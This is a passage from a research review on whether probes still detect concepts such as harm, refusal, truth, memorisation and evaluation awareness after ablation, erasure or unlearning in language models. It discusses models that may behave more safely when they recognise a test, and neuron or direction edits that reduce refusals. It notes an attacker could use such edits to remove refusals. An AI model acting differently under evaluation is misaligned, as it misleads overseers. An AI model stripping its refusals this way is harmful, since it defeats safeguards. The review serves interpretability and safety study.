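| Grammatical relation (41 labels) | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Detailed part of speech (45 labels) | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Broad part of speech (12 labels) | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In this run, INLP needed 779 projections for grammatical relations and 765 for detailed parts of speech, and random deletion did more damage than the erasure for both. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, these results are not evidence that BERT uses either property. With mean projection and LEACE, random deletion caused a loss of less than half a point, while the erasure caused a loss of between 4 and 29 points, so the evidence that BERT uses all three properties is much stronger than with INLP.

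However, the size of the effect changed greatly. Removing grammatical relations lowered performance by 87 points in the original study, but by 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. After either of these two more precise methods, a refitted probe was 14.3 percent accurate, slightly above the 11.4 percent for guessing. ΔAUC would probably have been about the same for both, yet mean projection lowered performance about twice as much. Some of the 15-point drop must therefore come from how mean projection changes the activation, not from the absence of the concept.

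The drop in accuracy also varied between kinds of words, which an average over all words doesn't show. When the researchers removed information about broad parts of speech, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 points with either precise method, while accuracy on verbs didn't fall.

When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back, accuracy rose to between 96.6 and 96.8 percent after mean projection or LEACE. After INLP it reached only 87.1 percent for grammatical relations, which suggests that INLP had removed much other information too. Accuracy can exceed the original 94.1 percent because this control includes extra training. Elazar and colleagues found that supplying labels and retraining improves even an undamaged BERT by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery should mean about 97 or 98 percent.

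### One direction or a whole subspace

These experiments removed the information before measuring behaviour. Many ablation studies instead delete only one direction. Jiang tested what deleting one direction can establish, using small models and tasks where the correct answer is known at every token.

The three tasks were parity, tracking the order of three objects through successive rearrangements (six orders are possible), and tracking bracket depth. Jiang trained five kinds of model on each task: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a design that carries a running state from token to token), and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Each model had four layers and fewer than a million parameters. Jiang trained each combination of model and task four times, which produced 60 models.

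Jiang deleted the probe's direction and then refitted the probe. In 58 of the 60 models, its accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the original. For the transformer on brackets, it was 1.000 before and after the deletion, and for Mamba on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Deleting all the directions that a multiclass probe uses made no difference either. So the deletion had not removed the information, and the change in task accuracy could not show whether the models needed it.

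On parity and the rearrangement task, deleting one direction cost between 0 and 4.9 percent of a model's accuracy above chance. Taken alone, this suggests that the models hardly use what the probe reads. (An appendix gives larger losses for parity, 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer, in a comparison with random directions of similar variance. The difference may come from the protocol, but it makes the 4.9 percent figure less secure than the refitting result.)

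Jiang then used INLP to delete up to 100 of the 128 dimensions and measured the relative loss:

loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A loss of 1 means the model performs at chance. If a model starts at 99 percent accuracy on parity, where chance is 50 percent, a loss of 0.9 leaves it at about 55 percent. The table gives averages over four runs. Chance for the probe is 0.5 on parity and 0.167 on rearrangements.

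| Model | Parity: refitted probe | Parity: loss | Rearrangements: refitted probe | Rearrangements: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.194 | 0.968 |
| Mamba | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.222 | 0.974 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.184 | 0.981 |
| LSTM | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.561 | 0.925 |
| GRU | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.349 | 0.853 |

In nine of the ten cases, the loss was between 0.78 and 0.98, while deleting equally many random directions caused a loss of at most 0.039. The models had seemed to depend very little on what the probe read, but they failed without it. A small loss after deleting one direction is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't depend on a concept.

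Inferring from a large loss that the model needs the concept requires more care. Only three of the ten cases reached chance in every run: both Mamba versions on parity, and Mamba-2 on rearrangements. After researchers deleted as many as 100 directions, the LSTM lost nearly all its ability to solve parity, but a refitted probe could still read parity with 86 percent accuracy. This is the same pattern as lost refusals with a high harm AUC. By Jiang's reasoning, the LSTM case cannot test necessity because the information was still there. The strongest results come from Mamba-2, where the probe fell nearly to chance and the loss was above 0.97 on both tasks.

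Another reason for caution in applying these results to harm and refusal is that the probe looked for the same answer the model had to produce. Most of these erasures were at the last layer, just before the output, and any model that produces the right answer must have it in some form by then. Harm and refusal are different variables, so a model could represent harm well without needing that representation to refuse.

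### The run where erasure cost nothing

One Mamba model was an exception. After INLP deleted 23 directions, a refitted probe scored 0.514 on parity, but the model still solved the task with no loss. This doesn't prove that the model can do without parity.

But the erasure was at the last of the model's four layers, after which only a normalisation step and the output layer should remain. Since the model still gave the right answers, its activations must still have contained parity in some form. The probe was linear, but normalisation is nonlinear because it divides an activation by a measure of its size, so the output could depend on information that the probe missed. At the layers where Jiang tested small neural networks as probes, they did at most 0.75 percentage points better than linear ones. That comparison used intact activations, so it doesn't rule out that information only a nonlinear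 probe could detect remains after an erasure.

### Larger models hold more copies

Subspace tests quickly become hard to interpret on the bracket task. No erasure reached chance within 100 directions, and deleting 100 random directions was enough to cause losses of 0.31 to 0.64. At 32 directions, the comparison is clearer for the transformer, which lost 0.83 after the erasure and 0.04 after random deletion. The LSTM lost 0.57 after the erasure and 0.28 after random deletion, so about half its loss could have come from deleting any 32 directions.

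Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the tasks, Pythia with 160 million parameters and Mamba with 130 million. Their activations have 768 numbers, and Jiang removed at most 256 directions. On parity, the average loss was 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, compared with less than 0.03 for random deletion. But a refitted probe fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs across parity and brackets, and Pythia's loss on parity varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.35). Jiang treats the averages as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure.

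These models are tiny by current standards, and a chat model's activations have thousands of dimensions. If wider models hold more copies, as the comparison between widths 128 and 768 suggests, complete erasure by INLP may be impractical in the models people most want to study. LEACE avoids INLP's long series of deletions, but Jiang did not test it.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports the same difficulty with truth. Deleting one direction left the fact fully readable from the rest of the activation. Deleting two, four or eight directions reduced decodability to about 0.6 at layer 32, but it stayed between 0.91 and 1.00 at layer 24. At both layers, the fact was more readable after deleting eight directions than after deleting four. The paper describes its ablation result as "uninterpretable rather than negative", which is right when behaviour is unchanged but the information may still be available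 to the model.

The effect of ablation also depends on the layer. In fine-tuned Pythia, Jiang's probe for bracket depth worked best in layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy most in layer 7, by 30 points. In Mamba, the probe worked best in layer 23, where deleting the direction lowered accuracy by less than one point, and the largest drop was 46 points in layer 19. A researcher who ablates only at the layer with the highest AUC could miss the layer where the model is most sensitive.

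Jiang also ran fine-tuned Mamba on one input and replaced the activation at a single position in layer 22, a late layer, with the activation from another input. This moved the model's score for the second input's parity 97.5 percent of the way from its value on the first input to its value on the second. The whole activation almost determined the answer, even though deleting any single direction the study tried there had little effect.

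### Features that change the output and features that change the probe

Deleting a direction removes everything that lies along it at once, so this test can't separate the effects of different features. Two studies from 2026 split the activations into smaller features to test whether the ones that produce a probe's score also produce the model's output.

*Decodability is Not Causality* did this for a truth probe in the chat model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers instructed the model to answer factual questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the choice between "True" and "False". The top 200 of both lists shared 22 features, which is a small overlap but more than the two or three or so expected by chance.

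As described earlier, deleting features on both lists flipped more answers than deleting those that only the probe weights heavily. Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 percent of answers. Deleting sixteen shared features flipped 12.1 percent, two thirds as many, but barely changed the probe's score. A frozen probe's score could therefore stay high after an edit that had substantially changed the model's answers.

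The separation was less sharp when the researchers selected the features on half the data and tested them on the rest. Shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers, compared with 8.5 percent for probe-only features and 1.0 percent for random ones. Choosing features from the probe worked better when the selection took account of how strongly each feature was active, and 16 features chosen this way flipped 17.6 percent of answers. So the probe did contain information about what the model uses, but the size of its weights was not a good way to identify it. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

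In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced circuits, which are networks of features that influence one another across layers. For each prompt, they built one circuit to explain a probe's score and another to explain the next token. For example, a probe might give a high toxicity score to a toxic quotation in a harassment report, while the model continues with the harmless word "removed". They then deleted the features found in only one of the two circuits.

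The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. A flip means that the most likely next token changed.

| Features deleted | Toxicity score | Token flips | Truthfulness score | Token flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's circuit | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's circuit | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both circuits | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

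For toxicity, one deletion changed the model's outputs but barely changed the probe score, and the other did the reverse. This double dissociation is stronger evidence for separate encodings than a high probe score after a single deletion. With only the first result, the probe might have been insensitive to damage, but its score fell by more than half when researchers deleted the features it relied on.

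The result was weaker for truthfulness. Deleting the probe's features also changed a quarter of the tokens, and the features shared by both circuits had the largest effect on the score. In Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the probe-only features for truthfulness changed neither the score nor the tokens, so there was no double dissociation.

Palit and colleagues chose the features in the token's circuit because those features supported the most likely token, so it is not surprising that deleting them made another token more likely. The new token can be a harmless synonym, which is a much smaller change than losing a behaviour such as refusal. They measured the score along a fixed probe direction, so a drop from 102.5 to 41.3 doesn't show how much a refitted probe could still detect.

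### Detecting, steering and silencing

A direction can pass one test of its importance and fail another. A direction detects a concept if activations along it separate positive from negative examples of that concept. It steers the model if adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour, and it silences a behaviour if deleting the direction makes that behaviour less common.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) studied the realization effect, in which people take different risks after losses they have locked in than after losses that exist only on paper. A linear readout of Gemma's activations could detect the relevant condition, but steering along that representation failed to control the model's choices. This is consistent with the model encoding the condition without using it, although the model may instead have used a copy that the steering did not reach. The paper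 leaves open whether the result is specific to Gemma, to this effect, or to tasks with numerical answers.

An informal experiment posted on an online forum compared all three tests. It covered refusal in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B, and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) in Llama 3. The experimenter estimated each direction in two ways, from the difference between class means and from logistic regression. Most of the directions detected the behaviour with an AUC of at least 0.91, and steering worked throughout, according to the post. Silencing depended on the method:

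| Behaviour and model | Difference between means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama 3 | Silences | Silences |
| Refusal, Gemma 2 | Fails | Silences |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3 | Silences | Fails |
| Refusal, Mistral 7B | Fails | Fails at three of four checkpoints |

In Gemma 2, deleting the difference between the two classes' means raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. The suggested explanation is that the classes also differed in something irrelevant, such as formality or length, which dominated the difference between their means. After the experimenter removed the direction of greatest variation within the classes and estimated the difference again, deleting the new estimate lowered the refusal rate by 17 points.

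According to the theory of erasure, deleting the difference between means in Gemma 2 should have removed more readable information than deleting the logistic regression's direction. But deleting the difference between means had no useful effect on behaviour, while deleting the logistic regression's direction suppressed refusal. The post does not report refitted probes, so the difference in readable information is only a mathematical expectation.

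The experimenter also proposed a rule for choosing between the original and the adjusted difference, based on the cosine between them. Across 22 cases, the rule correctly separated the 17 directions that silenced a behaviour from the 5 that didn't. But the cut-off of 0.80 came from the same data, so the perfect score doesn't test the rule. The results also haven't been formally reviewed. They are useful mainly as a warning that a high AUC and successful steering don't guarantee that deletion will work.

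### Fragility, need and a handle on behaviour

Jiang argues that silencing one direction shows only whether the model is fragile to losing that direction, whereas the forum post presents it as a test of whether the model needs the concept. The behaviour may survive because the model uses another copy of the concept, or disappear because one component needs the information in a particular form, even though it is still available elsewhere. In both cases, a refitted probe can still read the concept, so the experiment has not tested a model without it.

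The experiment is still useful, though the objection seems right about need. When deleting a direction reliably stops a behaviour and deleting comparable random directions doesn't, researchers can change the behaviour by changing that direction. Jiang's controls support this. Deleting random directions that carried about as much variance as the probe's direction never lowered relative accuracy by more than 0.004, so where deleting the probe's direction did damage accuracy, the amount of variance deleted could not explain the drop. Being able to change a behaviour may be all that matters to a developer who wants to prevent it or an attacker who wants to remove refusals.

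If deleting a direction changes the model's behaviour a lot, and the controls are good, researchers have shown that they can influence the behaviour through that direction. They can conclude very little from unchanged behaviour until they have shown that the concept can no longer be read from the model's activations.

Even when removing a feature changes a model's output, people can be wrong about what the feature controls. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues (2024) showing that an intervention can change a model's output through a pathway that is normally dormant. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, deleting 16 shared features from the model that had been told to deceive changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The features affected whether the model answered "True", but deleting them did not make it honest, and its accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent.

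To test whether a model needs the concept of harm to refuse requests, researchers could start with an intact model and erase its representation of harm, but not of refusal, before the point where it computes whether to refuse. They would confirm that refitted probes, including nonlinear ones, detect harm no better than chance. They would then count refusals and compare them with the count after a random deletion of the same size. If refusals of harmful requests collapsed only after the erasure of that representation, that would be good evidence that refusal depends on the concept. If they continued, the model would have to be relying on something else, or on a trace of harm that the probes had missed.

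## Does the gap also appear in unlearning and in awareness of being tested?

Refusal may be a special case, because developers add it late in training, when a model has already learned a lot about harm from ordinary text. Unlearning and awareness of being tested allow a comparison. In unlearning, developers train a model to stop producing certain knowledge, and researchers have found much the same gap there as with refusal. Models also tend to remark, in the middle of their reasoning, that someone may be testing them. It is still unclear whether the gap appears for this behaviour, because the main intervention study did not calculate an AUC after its intervention.

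### Making a network forget airplanes

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) studied unlearning in image classifiers, which take little enough compute to train many times. They started with a network that sorts photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes, and used seven unlearning methods to make it forget one class, airplanes. Most of these methods change the network's weights, but one, POUR-P, leaves the earlier layers unchanged and only projects the activations that feed the last layer.

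They measured behaviour by counting how many airplane photographs the network still labelled correctly. To measure what remained inside the network, they froze every layer except the last and trained a new last layer on all ten classes with the correct labels. The new layer is a refitted probe, scored by accuracy rather than AUC.

The original network labelled 98.7 percent of the airplanes correctly. The other networks in the table labelled none correctly, but a probe could still pick out many airplanes from their activations. The last two columns give the share of the original probe score that remains, measured from two different baselines.

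| Network | Probe accuracy on airplanes | Share left, measured from guessing | Share left, measured from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Unlearned with POUR-P | 83.4% | 83% | 72% |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 74.7% | 73% | 56% |
| Unlearned with SSD | 70.2% | 68% | 47% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 46.0% | 41% | 2% |
| Retrained without airplanes | 45.1% | 40% | 0% |

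### Why a retrained model is the better baseline

Guessing among ten classes gives 10 percent accuracy. But Yong and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on the nine classes other than airplanes, and a probe on such a network still recognised 45.1 percent of the airplanes. The network had learned features that distinguish birds, ships and trucks, and the probe, a new last layer trained on labelled airplanes, could use those features to recognise airplanes.

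The share left in the table is

share left = (score after unlearning − baseline) / (original score − baseline)

Measured against guessing, SCRUB seems to have left 41 percent of the information about airplanes in place. But the retrained network scores 40 percent on the same measure, even though it never saw the airplane photographs. Measured against the retrained network, SCRUB left only 2 percent, while POUR-P left 72 percent.

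An AUC of 0.5 would be an even more misleading target. The probe on the retrained network labelled 98.3 percent of the other photographs correctly, so it mistook at most 1.7 percent of them for airplanes. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, identifying 45 percent of airplanes at that false-positive rate corresponds to an AUC of at least about 0.92. If successful unlearning required an AUC of 0.5, even the retrained network would count as remembering airplanes.

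For refusal, the closest equivalent is a base model with no safety training. Llorente-Saguer's harm probes scored about as well on base models as on the models without refusal.

Yong and colleagues retrained ten networks rather than one, because networks trained on the same data with different random seeds also differ. They compared networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two networks agree about which images resemble one another, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On airplane photographs, pairs of retrained networks scored between 0.78 and 0.84, while none of the seven unlearned networks scored above 0.63 against the retrained ones. SCRUB scored 0.52, lower than the original network's 0.58, although its probe score had almost matched retraining. A matching probe score is therefore weak evidence that an unlearned network resembles one that never saw the data.

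The probe score was also a poor guide to how easily a network relearned airplanes. Yong and colleagues trained the networks again on five airplane photographs and counted the passes through the data needed to reach 90 percent accuracy on new airplanes. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached 90 percent, in 44 to 48 passes. SSD needed only 25 to 35, as its higher probe score would suggest. But Amnesiac, with a probe score of 75 percent, didn't reach 90 percent in any of three runs. SCRUB needed four or five passes, but by then it labelled none of the other test photographs correctly, so it was probably just calling nearly everything an airplane.

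A short proof in the same paper shows why you can't tell from the network's answers what it has forgotten. Suppose the last layer multiplies each activation by a matrix W, and some non-zero vector z satisfies Wz = 0. Adding z to the activation of every airplane photograph changes none of the network's answers, but it changes the score of any linear probe whose weights have a non-zero dot product with z.

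### Behaviour changes first

Yong and colleagues measured their networks once, after unlearning. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured language models throughout further training and found that the size of the gap depends on when researchers measure it. They continued training on a narrower range of text, without an unlearning method or any penalty for the material they had left out.

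Luo and colleagues ran most of their experiments on an artificial grammar, in which a symbol expands into a pair of lower-level symbols, and so on down to the tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six possible expansions, which act as synonyms. The researchers trained a small transformer on the full grammar, then continued training it on sequences that used only three of the six.

The three deleted expansions soon fell from half of the model's output to almost none. To test whether the model still represented them like their permitted synonyms, the researchers replaced a permitted expansion in the input with a deleted one and compared the model's activations near the end of the two sequences. A similarity of 1 means the model represents the two expansions in the same way. This measure doesn't require a probe, either frozen or refitted. The similarity stayed close to 1 long after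 the model had stopped producing the deleted expansions, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

The researchers also tested whether the model could still use the deleted expansions, by giving it sequences with those expansions in the context and a permitted continuation at the end. While the similarity stayed near 1, the model predicted the last token almost as well as the grammar allows. This is better evidence than a high probe score, because the model itself used information it no longer expressed in its output.

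Luo and colleagues explain the delay by how the weights move during training. With Adam, the optimiser they used, each update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If the updates keep pushing a weight the same way, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they point in random directions and partly cancel, it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance D is therefore

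- D/η for a steady push
- (D/η)² for random drift

If the learning rate is cut to a third, a steady push takes 3 times as long to produce the same change, and random drift takes 9 times as long. Across three learning rates, the loss of the behaviour slowed as expected from a steady push, and the loss of the representation slowed as expected from random drift. The representation also decayed on the same schedule when the researchers changed the training loss to stop pushing against a token once the model had made it unlikely enough. So the narrower training seems to push directly against the behaviour, while the representation decays through accumulated noise.

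If this also holds for large models, a high AUC soon after fine-tuning may partly reflect how little the model has been trained. Weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, made the representation disappear sooner, while a pull toward the original weights could preserve it indefinitely.

There is less evidence beyond the artificial grammar. Luo and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on English and French and then continued with English only. It stopped writing French before step 100, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after step 100. The model recovered French immediately when the researchers reintroduced it before this deterioration, but relearned it much less readily when they reintroduced it later. In two code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers saw a similar delay only in some cases.

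### Text that a model has memorised

Language models can recite some texts, such as common software licences, almost word for word. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, asked whether a probe can still detect this memorisation in a model's activations after unlearning. They paired each memorised text with a paraphrase that the model can't recite. A probe could separate a single pair by its wording alone, so they trained the probe on all the pairs but one and tested it on the one left out.

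They first deleted the probe's direction from one layer of Pythia-70m. They measured the probe's accuracy at telling memorised texts from paraphrases, minus its accuracy at telling apart two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. At that layer, the deletion reduced this difference from 0.643 to 0.161, but it partly recovered in later layers. The model kept reciting, and the average probability of each memorised token fell by at most 11 percent. This is the opposite of the refusal result, because the deletion made memorisation harder for the probe to detect but left the behaviour almost intact.

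Four unlearning methods, which retrain the model instead of deleting a direction, had the reverse effect. For example, gradient ascent, which trains a model to make chosen text less likely, lowered the log-probability of the memorised texts by 62 nats per token and ruined the model's other predictions, but a refitted probe in the last layer still had an accuracy of 0.929. Across the four methods, the accuracy was 0.857 or 0.929. The test used seven pairs of texts, so these values mean 12 and 13 correct answers out of 14, a difference of one text.

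Rupa and Andy also compared a model with one that had never memorised the texts, which gives language models something like the retrained baseline. They trained a transformer with about 800,000 parameters to recite nine strings, and trained a second network on the same openings with random continuations. They then trained the first network to imitate the second.

| Network | Lowest probability of reciting a string | Best probe accuracy at any layer |
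|---|---|---|
| Memorised the strings | 0.98 | 1.000 |
| Memorised, then imitated the clean network | 0.00003 | 0.922 |
| Clean network | 0.000007 | 0.661 |

Imitation left about three quarters of the readability that memorising had added, according to the formula for the share left. The clean network's score was again well above 0.5. In Pythia-70m, random weights produced an average gap more than half as large as the trained model's (0.188 compared with 0.323), so part of what the probe detects does not come from training.

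### What a score below chance means

Rupa and Andy then trained Pythia-70m with a penalty on the difference between memorised texts and their paraphrases along the probe's direction, refitting that direction every 25 steps. The model recited less, and a new probe's accuracy in the last layer was 0 in one evaluation and averaged 0.107 over four runs in another. An earlier version of the paper was subtitled *Erasing the Cross-Sequence Memorization Signature Below Chance*, but in the current version they argue that a score below chance is not erasure.

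Rupa and Andy are right that a score below 0.5 can't be read as more complete erasure than a score of 0.5, because a probe with no information gets about half its answers right. A probe that gets every answer wrong has separated the two classes perfectly but swapped their labels, so reversing its answers gives an accuracy of 1. An AUC well below 0.5 likewise means that the probe still has information about the classes. In one of the small models, Rupa and Andy set the input vectors of the memorised tokens to zero, which destroyed the recitation, and the probe scored exactly 0.5.

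A frozen probe can reverse because the activations have moved since it was fitted. Refitting sets the probe's sign again, so a refitted probe should rarely do much worse than guessing on new examples of the same kind. Here, though, each test text was left out of the fitting data, and simple arithmetic shows how this can reverse the answers.

Suppose the memorised text scores 2 higher than its paraphrase in the first of three pairs and 1 lower in each of the other two, so the average difference is zero. If the researchers train the probe without the first pair, the average difference is −1, so the probe learns that memorised texts score lower and gets the first pair wrong. If they leave out either of the others, the average is +0.5, and the probe is wrong again. In general, when N differences d₁, …, d_N add up to zero, the average without pair j is −d_j/(N − 1), which has the opposite sign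 to d_j.

A linear erasure that equalises the class means over all the texts would create this situation. The penalty in Rupa and Andy's training pushes toward such an erasure, which may explain part of their result. If so, reversing the probe's answers would work for the texts used in the training but might not work for other memorised texts. The raw accuracy could then be 0.107 even if there were little or no general sign of memorisation.

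Rupa and Andy recommend reporting whichever is larger, the accuracy or 1 minus the accuracy, which turns 0.107 into 0.893. This keeps an auditor from mistaking a reversed probe for an erased concept, but it also raises the score expected by chance, which averaged 0.656 in their simulation with seven pairs. When they shuffled the labels and took the best of five layers, 5 percent of the results reached 0.929 or more. That threshold is strict for a single layer, but 0.893 is still weak evidence that the signature survived. The evidence for the signature is stronger in the unmodified model, where a probe on 30 texts from the training data had an accuracy of 0.965, far above the results with shuffled labels.

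A variant of the training that applied the penalty to activations averaged over the whole text came closer to erasure. A new linear probe on those averages scored between 0.548 and 0.568 in the middle layers, but the best nonlinear classifier still reached 0.789 there, and the linear probe returned to 0.929 in the last layer.

### What a model writes and what a probe reads

If a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, safety evaluations will make it look safer than it is. Researchers look for this recognition in the model's reasoning, where it may write something like "maybe this is a test", which they call verbalised awareness. They also use probes to look for a difference between test prompts and ordinary ones in the model's activations.

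Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the two in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They calculated a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", then applied it unchanged to real conversations and to questions from MASK, a test of honesty. In every model, the AUC was above 0.7 at the best layer. At several layers of the Olmo models, it fell below 0.5, so the direction ranked the prompts backwards. MASK questions also differ from ordinary conversations in style and subject, which the direction may partly detect.

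The models rarely wrote about being tested. Another language model rated each response from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test), and at least 93.9 percent of every model's responses got a 0. The probe's score hardly predicted which prompts would lead to such remarks. Its rank correlation with the ratings was below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models the direction predicted them no better than random directions did.

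The gap between what the models represent and what they write may be smaller than it looks, because the correlation could not have been high. If a share p of the responses get a non-zero rating and each response counts separately, the largest possible rank correlation is about √(3p(1 − p)). For Qwen3-32B, where p was about 5 percent, that maximum is 0.39, and the measured peak was 0.188. For Nemotron3-49B, where p was 0.17 percent, even a perfect probe couldn't exceed 0.07. The comparison with random directions is the more convincing part of the result.

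Heidari and colleagues added the direction to the activations of four models instead of removing it, and this raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Subtracting the direction didn't consistently lower the rating, since it was already close to zero. The direction can evidently trigger remarks about testing, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models' usual remarks depend on it.

### Switching off the remarks

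Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, did suppress the behaviour by editing neurons. They worked with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and three versions of OLMo 3. In reasoning that mentioned a test, they compared each neuron's activity in the sentences mentioning the test with its activity in the other sentences. They then held the most selective neurons at their average value from the other sentences while the model ran.

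Each model has about 1.8 million such neurons. Normally, between 12.6 and 51.8 percent of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Holding 5,000 of the neurons constant reduced this to at most 1.4 percent. Holding random neurons from the same layers constant had little effect. Scores on general tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following didn't change much.

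Feng and colleagues built a probe to look for awareness of being tested that QwQ-32B doesn't put into words. They took 280 prompts that ask whether a text comes from testing or deployment, supplied both answers to each, and averaged the difference in activations. On 120 held-out prompts, the resulting direction had an AUC of 0.814 at the best layer, compared with an average of 0.476 for ten random directions. They chose the layer on the same 120 prompts, so 0.814 is probably a little too high.

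They then applied this probe, unchanged, to 262 passages in which the model had mentioned a test. The text was the same with and without the edit, so a change in wording couldn't explain a change in score. With 30,000 neurons held constant, the average score fell by 4.09 units, compared with 0.48 for random neurons. On the prompts alone, it fell by 1.98 units, compared with 1.07 for random neurons, so more than half of the 1.98-unit drop could come from disturbing so many neurons at once.

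These are changes in the average score, not in AUC. All the passages came from responses that mentioned a test, and the study reports no matching scores for deployment text after the edit. If the edit lowered the scores of deployment text by the same amount, the AUC would still be 0.814. If it lowered only the scores of test-related text, the AUC would fall, though a refitted probe might recover some or all of the loss. The probe also reads the last of 64 layers, and many of the most selective neurons promote words such as "test", so the lower score may partly reflect a weaker tendency to write those words.

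The edit also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests, even on questions where it hadn't mentioned a test with or without the edit. On those questions, holding 30,000 neurons constant lowered the refusal rate from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, while holding random neurons constant lowered it only to 54.5 percent. These answers had no remarks about being tested to begin with, so losing such remarks can't explain the drop.

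Feng and colleagues suspected that the same neurons also contribute directly to refusal. If Δ is the change that the edit makes to a layer's output and r is the refusal direction, they applied only

Δ' = Δ − (Δ·r)r

This applies the ablation formula to the edit itself, so the layer's output along r does not change. The model still hardly ever mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals came back. On SorryBench, a set of 440 potentially unsafe requests, the researchers attribute 48 to 57 percent of the drop in refusal to the refusal direction and 4 to 10 percent to the missing remarks about tests. A loss of unspoken awareness could explain at most the remaining 39 to 47 percent, which also includes the effects of any other internal changes the edit caused.

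## What else can keep the score high, and what should a report include?

A refitted probe can have a high AUC after an ablation even if the concept has not survived in the sense researchers claim. The harmful and benign test prompts may differ in wording, or later layers may have restored what the ablation removed. The probe's input may also be a vector that the ablation never changed, or an eraser fitted on too few examples may have missed part of its target. Most checks for these faults require little more than a few extra probe fits.

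### Wording that gives the label away

The simplest case is the final punctuation that separated AdvBench's harmful prompts from Alpaca's benign ones in Llorente-Saguer's fitting data. Testing on a held-out source would have exposed the problem. None of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a third collection, end in punctuation, so a classifier based only on final punctuation would score about 0.5 on HarmBench against Alpaca. With the punctuation stripped, Llorente-Saguer's probes had an average AUC of 0.961 on that comparison, close to the 0.992 on new AdvBench prompts.

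Other differences in wording are harder to remove. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven chat models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, to separate malicious from benign prompts. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the datasets used for training, but a classifier that only counted words and short word sequences usually exceeded 95 percent.

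The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each malicious prompt but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In the three models they tested this way, the probes still classified 63 to 92 percent of the rewritten prompts as malicious. When the researchers also rephrased these harmless prompts, the probes classified 83 to 100 percent of them as benign. The probes had evidently relied heavily on how requests are phrased in the malicious collections, and an ablation aimed at harm could leave that phrasing fully detectable by a probe.

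These probes also did badly on held-out sources. One set was trained on a collection of forbidden questions and on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. In six of the seven models, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of the harmless ones in Dolly, another instruction collection. Sentence type may explain this. If the harmful training examples are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, a probe can learn to detect questions, and it would then miss many HarmBench requests because most are instructions. Llorente-Saguer's probes were trained on two collections of instructions and transferred much better, so the choice of training data probably matters a lot.

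A 2026 forum analysis tried to measure how much phrasing can dominate a supposed harm direction. In each of nine models, it extracted a direction from pairs of refusing and complying phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course". It then projected 80 sentences onto that direction, in sets of four: a request for a tutorial on making a bomb, the same request about a candle, and a plain statement about each. Whether a sentence was a request or a statement explained 64 percent of the variance left after accounting for harmfulness, while harmfulness explained only 8 percent of the variance left after accounting for phrasing.

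If the scores were Gaussian, these figures would correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.97 for telling requests from statements and 0.66 for telling harmful sentences from neutral ones with the same phrasing. The effect of harmfulness was small and usually had the wrong sign, with the neutral sentence scoring higher in 77 percent of cases. A second direction, extracted from pairs of harmful and harmless requests, did no better.

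The analysis is a good reason to include the same mix of requests and statements in both classes, but it hasn't been through formal review, and it doesn't show that models lack a linear harm direction. The first direction came from short replies, whereas harm probes usually learn from harmful and benign prompts. The second was the direction along which the differences between paired requests varied most, which may not be the difference the pairs share.

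### Matched prompts and a text-only baseline

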